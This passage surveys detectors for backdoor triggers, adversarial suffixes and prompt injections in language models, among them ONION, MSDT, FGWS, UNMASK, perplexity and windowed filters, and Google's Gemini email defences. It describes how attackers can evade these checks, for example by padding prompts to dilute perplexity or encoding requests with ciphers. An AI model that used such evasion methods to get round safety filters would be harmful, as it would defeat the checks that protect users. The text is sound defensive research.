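A graphics processor can run many of these passes in parallel, but the total computation still grows with the number of passes. All three scores also penalise rare words unless the builder corrects for each word's surprisal without context, as PMI does.

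### ONION: deleting one word at a time

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known detector of the deletion type. It is meant for people who have downloaded a text classifier that may contain planted behaviour. The detector checks each input and removes likely trigger words before the input reaches the classifier.

ONION first computes the perplexity p₀ of the whole sentence with GPT-2. It then deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity pᵢ of what remains. The suspicion score of word i is

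fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.

ONION removes every word whose score is above a threshold and passes the rest of the sentence to the classifier.

Suppose a sentence containing an inserted nonsense word has a perplexity of 180. Removing that word lowers the perplexity to 60, so the word scores 180 − 60 = 120. Removing the main verb instead raises the perplexity to 210, so the verb scores 180 − 210 = −30. With a threshold of 50, ONION removes the nonsense word and keeps the verb.

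If the sentence has 12 tokens, one per word, its perplexity of 180 means an average surprisal of 5.2 nats per token and a total of 62.3. Deleting the nonsense word lowers the total by 17.3 nats, to 45.0. Part of that drop is the word's own surprisal, and the rest is the extra surprisal it caused in the words after it. Deleting the verb lowers the total by only 3.5 nats, which is less than the average for one token, so the average over the remaining 11 tokens goes up.

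A one-token word has a positive score exactly when deleting it lowers the total surprisal by more than the sentence's average surprisal per token. This condition is easy to meet, because almost every sentence contains words with above-average surprisal, and such a word has a positive score unless deleting it makes the following words harder to predict.

Qi and colleagues recommend setting the threshold as low as possible without hurting the classifier's accuracy on legitimate inputs. If no such inputs are available, they suggest a threshold of zero.

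### What ONION achieved in 2021

The tests used film reviews labelled positive or negative (SST-2), tweets labelled offensive or not (OffensEval) and news sentences on four topics (AG News). The classifiers were BERT and an older type of network, a BiLSTM. Three of the five attacks inserted trigger words, which were rare in the first attack, moderately common in the second and very common in the third. These attacks put one trigger in each film review, three in each tweet and five in each news sentence. A fourth attack inserted a fixed sentence. The fifth, RIPPLES, used rare words and a training method meant to keep the planted behaviour intact when a user later retrains the model.

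Attack success is the percentage of triggered inputs that the classifier assigns to the class the attacker chose. The table shows it for BERT without later retraining, before and after applying ONION with a tuned threshold.

| Trigger | SST-2 | OffensEval | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100 → 40 | 100 → 53 | 100 → 52 |
| Moderately common words | 100 → 33 | 100 → 23 | 100 → 13 |
| Very common words | 93 → 39 | 99 → 23 | 100 → 13 |
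| Fixed sentence | 100 → 76 | 100 → 59 | 100 → 37 |

Averaged over all classifiers and attacks, ONION lowered attack success by 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean inputs by about one point. The accuracy loss ranged from 0.3 to 1.9 points across the twelve cases in the table. RIPPLES still succeeded on 50% to 64% of inputs.

Of the three kinds of trigger word, rare words did best against ONION, which is surprising because they should be the easiest to spot. This may be because the classifier had seen the common words in harmless training text, so it learned to react only to several of them together. A single rare word that ONION failed to remove might be enough to trigger the planted behaviour.

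Some of the attack's remaining success comes from the classifier's ordinary errors rather than the trigger. Qi and colleagues analyzed the rare-word attack on SST-2 by grouping the reviews according to what ONION had removed. When it had removed only the trigger, which restores the original review, the classifier still chose the attacker's class 15% of the time, its ordinary error rate on those reviews. When the trigger remained, the attack always succeeded. Setting ONION's threshold to zero reduced the attack's success rate to 16%, close to the best possible result, and lowered accuracy on clean reviews by 1.9 percentage points.

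In the same analysis, ONION found 76% of the triggers, but only 56% of the words it removed were triggers. The others were mostly rare words. In one ordinary review, "soccer" scored 86.90, while in another review the trigger "mb" scored 86.88, so any threshold that removed "mb" would also remove "soccer".

ONION removed at least one word from 524 of the 1,821 clean reviews. This did little harm to a sentiment classifier, which can usually classify a review correctly with one word missing. But if every review that lost a word were flagged as an attack, the false positive rate would be 29%. The classifier was clearly more accurate on the reviews that ONION left alone (90.3%) than on those that lost one word (83.3%), though Qi and colleagues see no relation between accuracy and the number of words removed. Reviews with unusual wording may also be harder to classify even before any words are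 removed.

False alarms were far more common when others ran ONION on different text. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues applied it with a threshold of zero to translation examples meant for training Llama-2-7B, an LLM. It caught every example with a rare-word trigger, but it also flagged 76.5% of the clean examples in one collection and 85.4% in the other. *BadJudge* (2025), a study of planted behaviour in LLMs that grade other models' answers, also found ONION overly sensitive. Both results would be expected if any word above the sentence's average can trip the detector. A threshold of zero is therefore suitable only for a filter that removes flagged words without raising an alarm, in settings where losing a few words does no harm.

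### Why several outliers weaken the score

ONION deletes one word at a time, so when a sentence has several outliers, the remaining ones keep the perplexity high. The effect is strongest when the outliers are next to each other.

Ten ordinary tokens with an average surprisal of 4 nats have a perplexity of 55. If an attacker inserts a nonsense word that has a surprisal of 12 nats and adds 5 nats to the word after it, the perplexity rises to 178. Deleting the nonsense word would lower the perplexity by 123, so its score is 123. A second nonsense word next to the first adds only about 8 nats, because nonsense is less unexpected after other nonsense, and the perplexity rises to 225. Deleting either word brings it back to 178, so each scores 47, although deleting both would lower the perplexity by 170. A threshold of 50 would therefore catch the single word but miss the pair.

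The scores depend on how far apart the two words are. If they were at opposite ends of the sentence and each added the full 17 nats, each would score about 299, because perplexity grows exponentially with average surprisal. Scores are lower when outliers make each other less surprising or disrupt the same neighbours.

*Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect with thresholds chosen to reject about 5% of legitimate inputs. On SST-2, ONION missed 16% to 17% of inputs with one rare trigger word, 41% to 46% of those with two, and all of those with a trigger sentence. The pattern was less regular on other text. On long IMDb film reviews, ONION missed 7% of RIPPLES inputs, compared with 13% in the single-word attacks. On tweets, it missed 23% to 66% of inputs even with one rare word, perhaps because tweets already contain so many odd strings.

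Mutual support is especially strong in a full sentence, where each word is likely given the others, so deleting one may even raise the perplexity. *RAP* (2021) gives this reason for ONION's failure on natural trigger sentences. In *TrapVLA* (2026), ONION caught only four of 148 robot instructions with fluent triggers.

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues tried deleting words in groups. Their genetic algorithm starts with 60 versions of the sentence, each with a different random set of words deleted. It then combines and alters the versions with the lowest perplexity for up to 20 rounds. On AG News, with five rare triggers per text, attack success against BERT was 21%, compared with 52% for ordinary ONION. On OffensEval it was 24%, compared with 53%. When the trigger was a sentence, attack success on AG News was 9%, compared with 37%.

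These gains fit the explanation, but the genetic algorithm also deleted words more freely. In the rare-word test on SST-2, it lowered clean accuracy by 6.6 points, while ONION with a threshold of zero lowered it by 1.9 points and did slightly better against the attack. Qi and colleagues did not report results for the zero threshold on the other two collections, so it is unclear how much of the improvement there came from deleting words together. They judged the genetic algorithm too slow for practical use and no better overall.

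The number of triggers also affects a filter and an alarm differently. A filter must catch every trigger if a single remaining one is enough for the attack to work, while an alarm only has to catch one. If a detector catches each trigger with a probability of 0.76, independently of the others, it catches all five triggers in a text only 25% of the time but at least one of them 99.9% of the time.

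### Replacing GPT-2 with a masked model

GPT-2 predicts from the left only, while the BERT classifiers that ONION protects read in both directions. Roh, Cheng and Fang (2022), in *MSDT*, therefore kept the deletions but scored the shortened sentences with BERT. The score of a sentence W is its pseudo-log-likelihood,

PLL(W) = Σ log P(wₜ | all the other tokens of W),

which BERT computes by hiding each token in turn. MSDT deletes one token, scores what remains, and repeats this for every token. It then averages the scores and removes any token whose score is further from the average than a set distance.

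This takes many more passes than hiding each word once. A 20-token sentence has 20 shortened versions, each with 19 tokens to hide, so MSDT needs 380 masked predictions, while ONION needs 21 passes. The rule also ignores the direction of the difference. A token whose deletion makes the sentence much worse can be as far from the average as a trigger, so MSDT may remove words that the sentence needs.

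Roh and colleagues tested BERT classifiers with rare-word triggers, using one per text on SST-2 and five per text on AG News and DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

| | ONION: attack success left | MSDT: attack success left | ONION: clean accuracy lost | MSDT: clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 15.6% | 20.5% | 1.93 points | 0.04 points |
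| AG News | 52.3% | 22.0% | 0.44 points | 11.33 points |
| DBpedia | 57.7% | 16.0% | 1.00 point | 1.30 points |

MSDT looks much better where there are five triggers, but on AG News it reduces clean accuracy by one text in nine. Roh and colleagues conclude that MSDT loses less clean accuracy than ONION on both AG News and DBpedia, but their results contradict this. The comparison on AG News may also be unfair to ONION. Roh and colleagues state that they set ONION's threshold to zero, yet their figures for it match those Qi and colleagues obtained with a tuned threshold. A zero threshold would probably have removed more triggers.

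The examples suggest that BERT is more selective on some sentences. From a review that began "undercover brother does n't mb go far enough", ONION removed "undercover", "brother" and "mb", while MSDT removed only "mb". *Undercover Brother* is a film title, and context from the right may have helped BERT accept it. However, Roh and colleagues tested only inserted triggers and left substitutions, the task for which a masked model has the clearest advantage, to future work.

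### FGWS: rarity and effect on the classifier

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* presents FGWS, a four-step method that addresses substitutions without a language model. It relies on attackers' substitutes being rare.

1. Find the words in the input whose frequency in the classifier's training data is below a threshold.
2. List similar words for each of them, using the dictionary WordNet and a table of word vectors.
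3. Replace each rare word with the most frequent word on its list, if that word is more common than the original.
4. Run the classifier on both versions. Flag the input if confidence in the class first predicted has fallen by more than a second threshold.

In one example, an attack changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy". The classifier had been 99.9% confident that the original was positive, but labelled the altered version negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS replaced "impertinent" with "smart" and "odoriferous" with "sweet", which restored the original text. The classifier returned to 99.9% positive, so its confidence in "negative" fell by about 56 points, and FGWS flagged the input.

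FGWS looks up each word's frequency and synonyms separately, so the surrounding words matter only through their effect on the classifier. It would replace "odoriferous" in a description of a cheese just as it does in a description of a comedy, and would flag the text only if the replacement changed the classifier's confidence. It would never examine the misplaced "bill" in "The waiter brought the bill and she ate it with a spoon", because "bill" is a common word. For a classifier, measuring rarity and effect on the model has an advantage over a context score, since a rare but harmless word usually passes.

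The tests covered four automated attacks on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. FGWS detected 76% to 92% of successful attacks on IMDb reviews at a false positive rate of 9.3%, and 57% to 75% on the shorter SST-2 reviews at 11.4%. The difference may come from the frequency gap, which was 0.9 to 1.3 standard deviations on IMDb but only 0.4 to 0.6 on SST-2 among substitutes that appeared in the training data. Replacing rare words in clean reviews lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.2 points on IMDb and 1.8 on SST-2.

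The highest F1, 91.4%, comes from a test set in which half the inputs were attacks. Those attacks came from the same method as the examples used to tune the frequency threshold, so F1 would probably be lower on an unknown attack.

FGWS, which uses word frequency, did better than DISP, an earlier detector that uses context, in six of eight tests at nearly the same false positive rates. DISP has one BERT model trained to find altered words and another to restore the originals. It detected 64% to 88% of the attacks on IMDb and 57% to 69% on SST-2. DISP can also handle misspellings, which FGWS was not designed for.

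An attacker who knows about FGWS can choose substitutes as common as the words they replace. In preliminary experiments with this restriction, the attacks became much weaker because fewer substitutes were available. The paper leaves open whether FGWS would detect the attacks that still succeed.

### From classifiers to prompts

When an LLM writes an answer instead of choosing a class, a detector can measure how much a word in the prompt changes the probabilities of the answer, rather than the confidence in a class. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines such a measure with a context score to find trigger words in prompts. Masked diffusion models start with a blank answer and fill in many positions at once. They can also fill in a blank within the prompt, so the protected model itself can supply the probability of a masked prompt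 word.

Their detector, UNMASK, hides one prompt token at a time. It computes the token's probability c given the rest of the prompt and its probability m when the whole prompt is hidden. The independence score is

independence = m / (m + c) = 1 / (1 + exp(PMI)),

with PMI equal to log(c / m). A score of 0.5 means that the rest of the prompt makes the token neither more nor less likely. UNMASK also measures influence, which is how far the predicted answer shifts when the token is hidden, averaged over the five answer positions that change most. It multiplies the two scores and flags the prompt if its highest-scoring token is above a threshold.

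In a request to list the files in a folder, "files" might have c = 0.2 and m = 0.0002, while "please" has 0.01 for both (invented numbers). Their independence scores are then 0.001 and 0.5. If "files" has an influence of 4 and "please" has been made into a trigger with an influence of 3, multiplying independence by influence gives 0.004 and 1.5. The detector therefore flags "please", even though the word is plausible in a polite request, and does not flag "files", on which the answer should depend.

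Wang and colleagues tested two attacks on four models. At a 5% false positive rate, UNMASK detected 99.3% of the triggered prompts on average. On the attack with more varied aims, the detection rates were 12% to 51% for ONION, 39% to 80% for a score based on masked likelihood and 95% to 100% for UNMASK. ONION's highest-scoring word was the trigger in 33% to 91% of the prompts, compared with 94% to 100% for UNMASK. ONION may have done worse partly because it uses GPT-2, which is much smaller than the models under test.

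Neither part of the score was reliable alone. Influence was no better than chance in one setting, and independence caught only 66% of the triggers in another, where the product of the two caught 99%. An attacker can train the model to hide the shift in its first predictions, but in the one configuration tested, this reduced the attack's success from 82% to 6%. UNMASK needs full access to the model, and its probes depend on abilities that ordinary left-to-right LLMs lack. The tests used only inserted triggers.

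Published tests of word-level detectors on substitutions in LLM prompts are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. The closest experiment, *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026), altered the model's output rather than its prompt, replacing every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", while the model was still writing. In all 19 models, the average surprisal of the eight tokens after a replacement was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher than in an untouched answer. Yet fewer than 0.1% of the replies stated that someone had switched a word, and the share that remarked on an odd word ranged from 1% to 46%.

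The probabilities were a more consistent sign of tampering than the models' own comments, which is a reason to compute a score instead of relying on those comments. The rise in surprisal might be larger in a prompt, where the later words are fixed and don't change to fit the swapped word. However, a random noun in place of "the" is much easier to notice than a near-synonym chosen by an attacker.

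Some newer token-level detectors use a model's internal vectors instead of its probabilities. In *SIM*, a study of text anomalies in general, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out that BERT gives "am" and "is" very similar vectors, so the distance between vectors may barely reveal a grammatical error. Near-synonyms could pose the same problem. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) trains a detector to decide whether each token belongs to an injected instruction, rather than whether the token is likely.

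Prompts are also much longer than the film reviews used to develop most of these methods. In the 12-token sentence, the nonsense word added 17.3 nats and scored 120. If the other words had a perplexity of 60, a word that added the same amount would score about 8 in a 100-token prompt and about 0.4 in a 2,000-token prompt. ONION would need about 2,000 passes over the longer prompt to find that small difference.

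## Scoring whole prompts and short windows

Deleting words one at a time is impractical on a long prompt. A perplexity filter needs only one pass of a language model, and it rejects the prompt if the whole text's perplexity is above a threshold. An adversarial suffix has twenty or thirty unlikely tokens, so it should raise the perplexity much more than one odd word does, but the size of the increase depends on how much ordinary text comes with it.

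### How length hides a suffix

Suppose a prompt has 500 ordinary tokens that average 3 nats each, followed by a 25-token suffix that averages 9. The average for the whole prompt is

(500 × 3 + 25 × 9) / 525 = 3.29 nats.

The suffix raises the perplexity from about 20 to about 27, a smaller difference than that between many pairs of benign prompts. A window that lies entirely inside the suffix has a perplexity of exp(9), or about 8,100.

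More generally, if s suffix tokens average d nats more than the r ordinary tokens before them, they raise the average by

s × d / (r + s).

With s = 25 and d = 6, the rise is 3 nats after 25 ordinary tokens, which multiplies the perplexity by 20. After 2,000 ordinary tokens it is 0.07 nats, which raises the perplexity by 8%. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would catch this suffix only if at most 13 ordinary tokens came before it, and one with a threshold of 400 only if at most 25 did. The attacker usually decides what comes before the suffix, so they can easily evade the filter by padding the request with harmless text.

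### Early tests with GPT-2

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, tested the idea on 1,407 prompts from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search method that produces unreadable suffixes. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000 under GPT-2, and every prompt they counted as a real attack was above 200. They did not count prompts from the start of the search, which had no effect on the target model. Those prompts ended in 20 exclamation marks and had perplexities below 18, because after a few exclamation marks GPT-2 assigns a high probability to another. Text can therefore look bizarre to a reader and still have a low perplexity.

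For comparison, Alon and Kamfonas scored about 175,000 legitimate prompts from seven sources, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions, general instructions and requests about code. Some had perplexities ten times higher than those of the attacks. High scores were most common among single words and short phrases, particularly those with foreign words, mathematics, code, misspellings or unusual symbols. Perplexity could not be calculated for messages such as "yes" and "continue", because a one-token message has no earlier token to predict it from. They point out that such messages make sense only as replies, which is a reason to score a message together with the conversation before it.

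They then trained a classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, on two numbers: the prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. They judged it by F2, a relative of F1 that gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall).

The test set had 359 GCG attacks, 23 jailbreaks written by people and about 26,000 legitimate prompts. The paper doesn't state how many legitimate prompts each detector flagged, so the numbers in the last column are inferred from the F2 scores, assuming that every detector missed all the human-written jailbreaks.

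| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, GCG only | Implied false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% | 230 to 270 |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% | 20 to 85 |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% | 1 |

These would be false positive rates of about 1%, 0.1% to 0.3%, and almost zero. The simple thresholds did better than one might expect from the paper's conclusion that a perplexity filter alone risks a high false positive rate. A chat service would probably see more false alarms, because short, odd messages are common in real conversations, and only about 4% of the legitimate prompts were turns from such conversations.

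The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks. Length helped because each attack was a short request plus a long suffix, while many of the legitimate prompts with very high perplexity were only a few tokens long, so the classifier could learn to flag prompts that were both improbable and not too short. The formula above also explains why the attacks were easy to group. If the requests and suffixes are of similar quality and the suffixes have the same length, perplexity falls along a predictable curve as the request gets longer. If the same suffix came at the end of a 500-token document, the prompt's perplexity and length would both be typical of legitimate prompts, so neither would help the classifier detect the attack.

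None of the 23 human-written jailbreaks was caught. They were ordinary prose with ordinary perplexity.

### Perplexity over windows

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) compared two perplexity filters in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. One scored the whole prompt, and the other divided it into chunks of ten tokens and used the highest perplexity of any chunk, so that long prompts would not dilute the score. The protected model computed the perplexity for both filters. They tested five models with about seven billion parameters each.

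Before adding suffixes, they set each threshold at the highest score of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so neither filter flagged an unaltered request. The windowed filter caught all requests with a 20-token GCG suffix, and the whole-prompt filter missed only 1% on one model. The whole-prompt filter did well because an AdvBench request is usually one short sentence, so the suffix makes up much of the message. The test therefore provides little evidence about how much windows help in long prompts.

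The filters did worse on legitimate prompts. The table shows what share of instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary requests, each filter flagged.

| Scoring model | Whole prompt | Ten-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Jain and colleagues call the loss of one legitimate query in ten untenable, though they see a use for the filter where an alarm leads to another check. By contrast, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, calls perplexity filters appealing for their low false positive rate, on the grounds that legitimate inputs are rarely improbable. Both can be right about some traffic, because the rate depends on the prompts and on how strictly the builder sets the threshold.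 Jain and colleagues used a crude rule, setting the threshold at the maximum perplexity in a collection of prompts. That maximum depends only on the prompt with the highest perplexity, which may be why the rates vary so much between models.

### Choosing the window size

A single rare word can sharply raise the average surprisal of a short window, while a long window dilutes a short attack with ordinary tokens. The next table shows this for a 525-token prompt whose ordinary tokens all have a surprisal of 3 nats. It gives the highest window average when the prompt also contains one rare but legitimate word of 12 nats, a five-token insertion, or a 25-token suffix, the last two both at 9 nats per token. The windows move one token at a time, so one of them always covers as much of the unusual text as possible.

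| Window (tokens) | One rare word | Five-token insertion | 25-token suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 25 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 525 (whole prompt) | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

With a window of one token, the rare word scores higher than either attack, so any threshold that catches the attacks also flags the word. A window of five to ten tokens separates the rare word from both attacks. A window of 25 still separates the suffix well but leaves less than one nat between the short insertion and the rare word. No window size helps with a one-token trigger such as "cf", because it has the same effect on the average as a rare word with the same surprisal.

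Results also depend on where the windows fall. Jain and colleagues used windows that don't overlap, so a suffix can be split between two of them. If a ten-token suffix had five tokens in each, both windows would average 6 nats, instead of the 9 that one window would average if it held the whole suffix. Only a run of at least 19 tokens is certain to fill a ten-token window. Overlapping windows avoid this problem with almost no extra computation, since the model has already computed the surprisals, but they also give ordinary text more chances to produce a high score.

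A prompt with more windows is more likely to trigger a false positive, even if the windows don't overlap. If one ordinary window in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, and windows are independent, a 500-token prompt with 50 windows has a 5% chance of a false positive. A 10,000-token document with 1,000 windows has a 63% chance. A windowed filter therefore flags more ordinary inputs as they get longer, while a whole-prompt filter misses more attacks. A threshold chosen using short chat messages will not give the same false positive rate on long documents.

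Jain and colleagues compared window sizes on a version of GCG that also tried to keep perplexity low. A 10-token window worked best on average across suffixes of 5, 10 and 20 tokens. It let through 27% of the 5-token suffixes, 32% of the 10-token ones and 17% of the 20-token ones. Straddling could explain why the longest suffixes were the easiest to catch, but not why the 5-token suffixes were easier to catch than the 10-token ones, because a shorter suffix has fewer odd tokens to raise any window's average.

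Alshaalan and Rodrigues, whose own detector looks for a lasting change in entropy, ran a harsher comparison. They took 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five search methods, most of them designed to produce readable text, and chose 1,012 legitimate prompts with a similar distribution of perplexity. The whole-prompt filter was bound to fail because the perplexities were matched, and its AUROC was 0.46 with LLaMA-2-7B as the scoring model. Windowed filters did somewhat better. Across window sizes of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens, the best F1 was 0.74, not far above the 0.67 that comes from flagging every prompt. Only 17% to 46% of the windowed filters' alarms were inside the suffix, depending on the window size.

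### Choosing the scoring model

Jain and colleagues used the protected model as the scorer. This adds almost no computation but makes the filter depend on that model, so the builder has to measure the false positive rate again after every model update. A company that uses a model through another firm's service may not have access to the input token probabilities.

A separate small model avoids both problems but adds time. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* documents a deployed example, a filter in the company's NeMo Guardrails software that uses GPT-2 Large. On ten prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens, the check took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds on average with a graphics processor and two to three seconds without one. GPT-2 can process only 1,024 tokens at once, so longer inputs need extra passes. It is also an English model from 2019, and NVIDIA warns of significantly more false positives on code and other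 languages. A newer model would assign such text a higher probability, but it might do the same for some attacks.

The NVIDIA filter computes the perplexity of the beginning and the end of any input longer than 20 words, rather than sliding a window along the prompt. This suits attacks that add a string at either end, but it could miss a string in the middle of a document. The default threshold of 1,845.65 catches 49 of 50 GCG attacks and falsely flags 0.04% of prompts that are not jailbreaks. The detection rate isn't an independent result, because NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, which guarantees that about 49 of them reach it.

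The software offers another check for jailbreaks written in ordinary prose. It divides the input's length by its perplexity and flags *high* values, which indicate long, fluent text. An input with a length of 2,000 and a perplexity of 20 scores 100, above the default threshold of 89.79, whatever its subject. On a mixture of public collections, this check caught 31% of jailbreaks and flagged 7.4% of other prompts. Some of the false alarms were mislabelled jailbreaks, and many were long instructions of the kind companies write for their own models. The check relies on people's tendency to write long jailbreaks and doesn't test whether any part of the text fits its context.

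### Filters on retrieved emails

When software fetches an email for the model to summarise, the builder knows which part of the prompt an outsider wrote and can score that part alone. Google's researchers did this in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. The attacker plants text in an email to make Gemini send the user's passport number to an outside address. The paper describes both a filter on the whole email and a windowed one. (It states that the filter refuses an email if the log-likelihood is above the threshold, but the sign must be the other way round, since improbable text has a low log-likelihood.)

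They tested three automated attacks. Beam Search appends a suffix of random-looking tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP write their instructions in natural language. With the threshold set to flag 1% of legitimate emails, the perplexity filter gave these detection rates on early versions of Gemini 1.5:

| Model | Beam Search | Actor Critic | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75% | 0% | 0% |
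| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.75% | 0% | 0% |

The best window was 20 tokens, twice the size that worked best for Jain and colleagues. With this window, the filter caught 81% of the attacks with no false alarms and 90.5% at a false positive rate of 0.5%. All of these detection rates probably come from very few attacks. For example, 68.75% is 11 out of 16, 81% is about 17 out of 21, and 90.5% is about 19 out of 21.

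The legitimate emails were 1,000 spam messages, each combined with ten different user requests. The paper warns that one threshold and window size may not suit every topic, because content like code and web addresses naturally scores high. A programmer's inbox, full of error logs and links, could have a false positive rate well above the 1% measured on spam.

On Gemini 2.0, the filter did little to stop the attacks at the same nominal false positive rate of 1%. In a test with calendar invitations, Beam Search's success rate fell from 98.6% without any defence to 97.8% with the filter, and TAP's fell from 100% to 99.8%. Actor Critic's natural wording should have made it hard to detect, but its success rate fell from 96.8% to 65.4%, perhaps because the filter caught its strongest text.

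The two Beam Search results seem contradictory because the tests measured different things. The Gemini 1.5 figures are the share of attack texts that the filter caught. The Gemini 2.0 figures are the success rate of each attack's best text, counting only the cases where the filter missed it. If a filter catches 12 of 16 texts, four remain, and one of those may work nearly every time. An attacker who can generate several texts and keep the best one therefore gains a lot when a filter misses even a few.

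### Counting characters per token

Some attackers disguise a request with a cipher or an encoding that the model can read but a safety filter can't. *Broken-Token* describes a way to detect this without a language model. Encoded text contains few strings common enough to have their own tokens, so the tokeniser breaks it into many short pieces. The detector divides the number of characters in the prompt by the number of tokens and flags the prompt if the result is below a threshold.

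In one example, GPT-4o's tokeniser splits a 613-character English passage into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold is 2.92 characters per token for this tokeniser, and 2.69, 2.71 and 2.81 for those of Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, respectively.

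The test used 19,816 English prompts and five disguised versions of each: the Caesar cipher, reversed text, binary digits, Base64, and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. Accuracy was at least 99.1% for every disguise and tokeniser, and the method worked on texts as short as about three tokens. The thresholds appear to come from the test prompts, but this probably matters little because the gap between ordinary and encoded text is so wide. The errors may matter more to a builder than they seem to, because only a sixth of the prompts were ordinary. An overall accuracy of 99.8% means about 240 errors, and if all of them were false alarms, they would affect 1.2% of the ordinary prompts.

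Perplexity under three small models did not clearly separate the same encoded prompts from the originals. One likely reason is that some encodings are repetitive. In a long string of binary digits, for example, the next character is easy to predict because it is nearly always a zero, a one or a space. The character count also adds almost no computation, since the system has to tokenise the prompt anyway.

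Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a short encoded passage inside ordinary English. If 30 tokens averaging 2.1 characters follow 300 tokens averaging 4.8, the overall average is about 4.6, far above every threshold. *Broken-Token* proposes a sliding window of five tokens and shows it working on one example, but it reports measured results only for fully encoded prompts. A serial number or web address might be enough to trigger a false alarm in such a small window.

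Ordinary Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so the method confuses them with encoded English. The paper proposes tokenising the text again with GPT-2's tokeniser, which often needs several tokens for one Chinese character. Decoding those tokens separately and adding up their lengths gives a total greater than the length of the text, whereas the two are equal for English and encoded English. The system can use this difference to identify the script and treat such prompts separately. The paper does not attempt to detect encoded Chinese or Arabic.

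The character count doesn't measure whether words belong together. "The waiter brought the bill and she ate it with a spoon" passes, and so does an injected instruction in plain English. Even a nonsensical suffix may pass, because GCG and similar searches pick tokens from the tokeniser's vocabulary, which includes many whole words. The Beam Search sample in Google's paper contains "Competitive", "shipped" and "Implementation", which are all long, common strings, in a senseless order. A perplexity filter can catch that suffix, while the character count is better suited to the encoded prompts that perplexity failed to separate.

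## Finding where inserted text begins and ends

A windowed filter locates inserted text only roughly. If a ten-token window has high perplexity, the inserted text may fill the window, cover half of it or run on into the next one. A rough location is enough to reject a prompt, but a system that cuts out the insertion and answers the rest of the message has to identify the insertion's first and last tokens.

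Two published detectors look for where inserted text begins and ends. One labels every token as natural or adversarial, and the other looks for the point where the model's uncertainty rises and then stays high. Both add up evidence over neighbouring tokens, so they suit long insertions much better than single words.

### Measuring the location

If the attacker's text occupies tokens 11 to 30 and a detector marks tokens 9 to 28, then 18 of the 20 marked tokens are right, and the detector has found 18 of the attacker's 20. Token precision, token recall and token F1 are all 0.90. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of tokens in both spans by the number in either, here 18/22, or 0.82. The two measures are linked by

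IoU = F1 / (2 − F1),

as long as both count the same tokens, so the IoU always looks worse but adds no information.

Both measures weight the two kinds of error equally, although their consequences differ. Because the detector wrongly marked tokens 9 and 10, the system deletes two of the user's words. Because it missed tokens 29 and 30, part of the attack stays in the prompt. This may not matter for an adversarial suffix, if Lin and colleagues are right that such an attack fails when any of its words is missing. But if half of an injected instruction remains, a model may still be able to follow it.

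### Labelling every token

In *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) consider two possible sources for each token. A natural token comes from ordinary language, so its probability p₀ is the one a language model gives it. An adversarial token comes from a search program, which they assume picks every printable token equally often, so its probability p₁ is 1/N, where N is the number of printable tokens. They acknowledge that this is a crude picture of an attack, but it needs no examples of attacks.

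Choosing the better explanation for each token separately would flag every rare word. The method therefore charges a penalty λ each time the label changes from one token to the next. With c = 1 for a flagged token and c = 0 for a natural one, it looks for the labels that minimise

Σ −[(1 − cᵢ) log p₀,ᵢ + cᵢ log p₁,ᵢ] + λ Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ| + µ Σ cᵢ.

The last term discourages or encourages flagging in general, depending on the sign of µ. This formula is the one to implement. It comes from a 2024 revision and also appears in the version for a 2025 workshop. The first version stated the problem as a maximisation and gave the penalty on label changes the wrong sign, so its formula would reward those changes.

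With 50,000 printable tokens, log p₁ is −10.8, so flagging a token to which the language model gives a log-probability of −14 gains 3.2. Take λ = 10 and µ = 0. Flagging one such token in the middle of a text requires two label changes, one before it and one after, for a total penalty of 20, so the method does not flag it. Seven in a row are enough, because their gain of 22.4 exceeds the penalty. At the end of the text, only one label change is needed, so the penalty is 10 and four tokens are enough, with a gain of 12.8.

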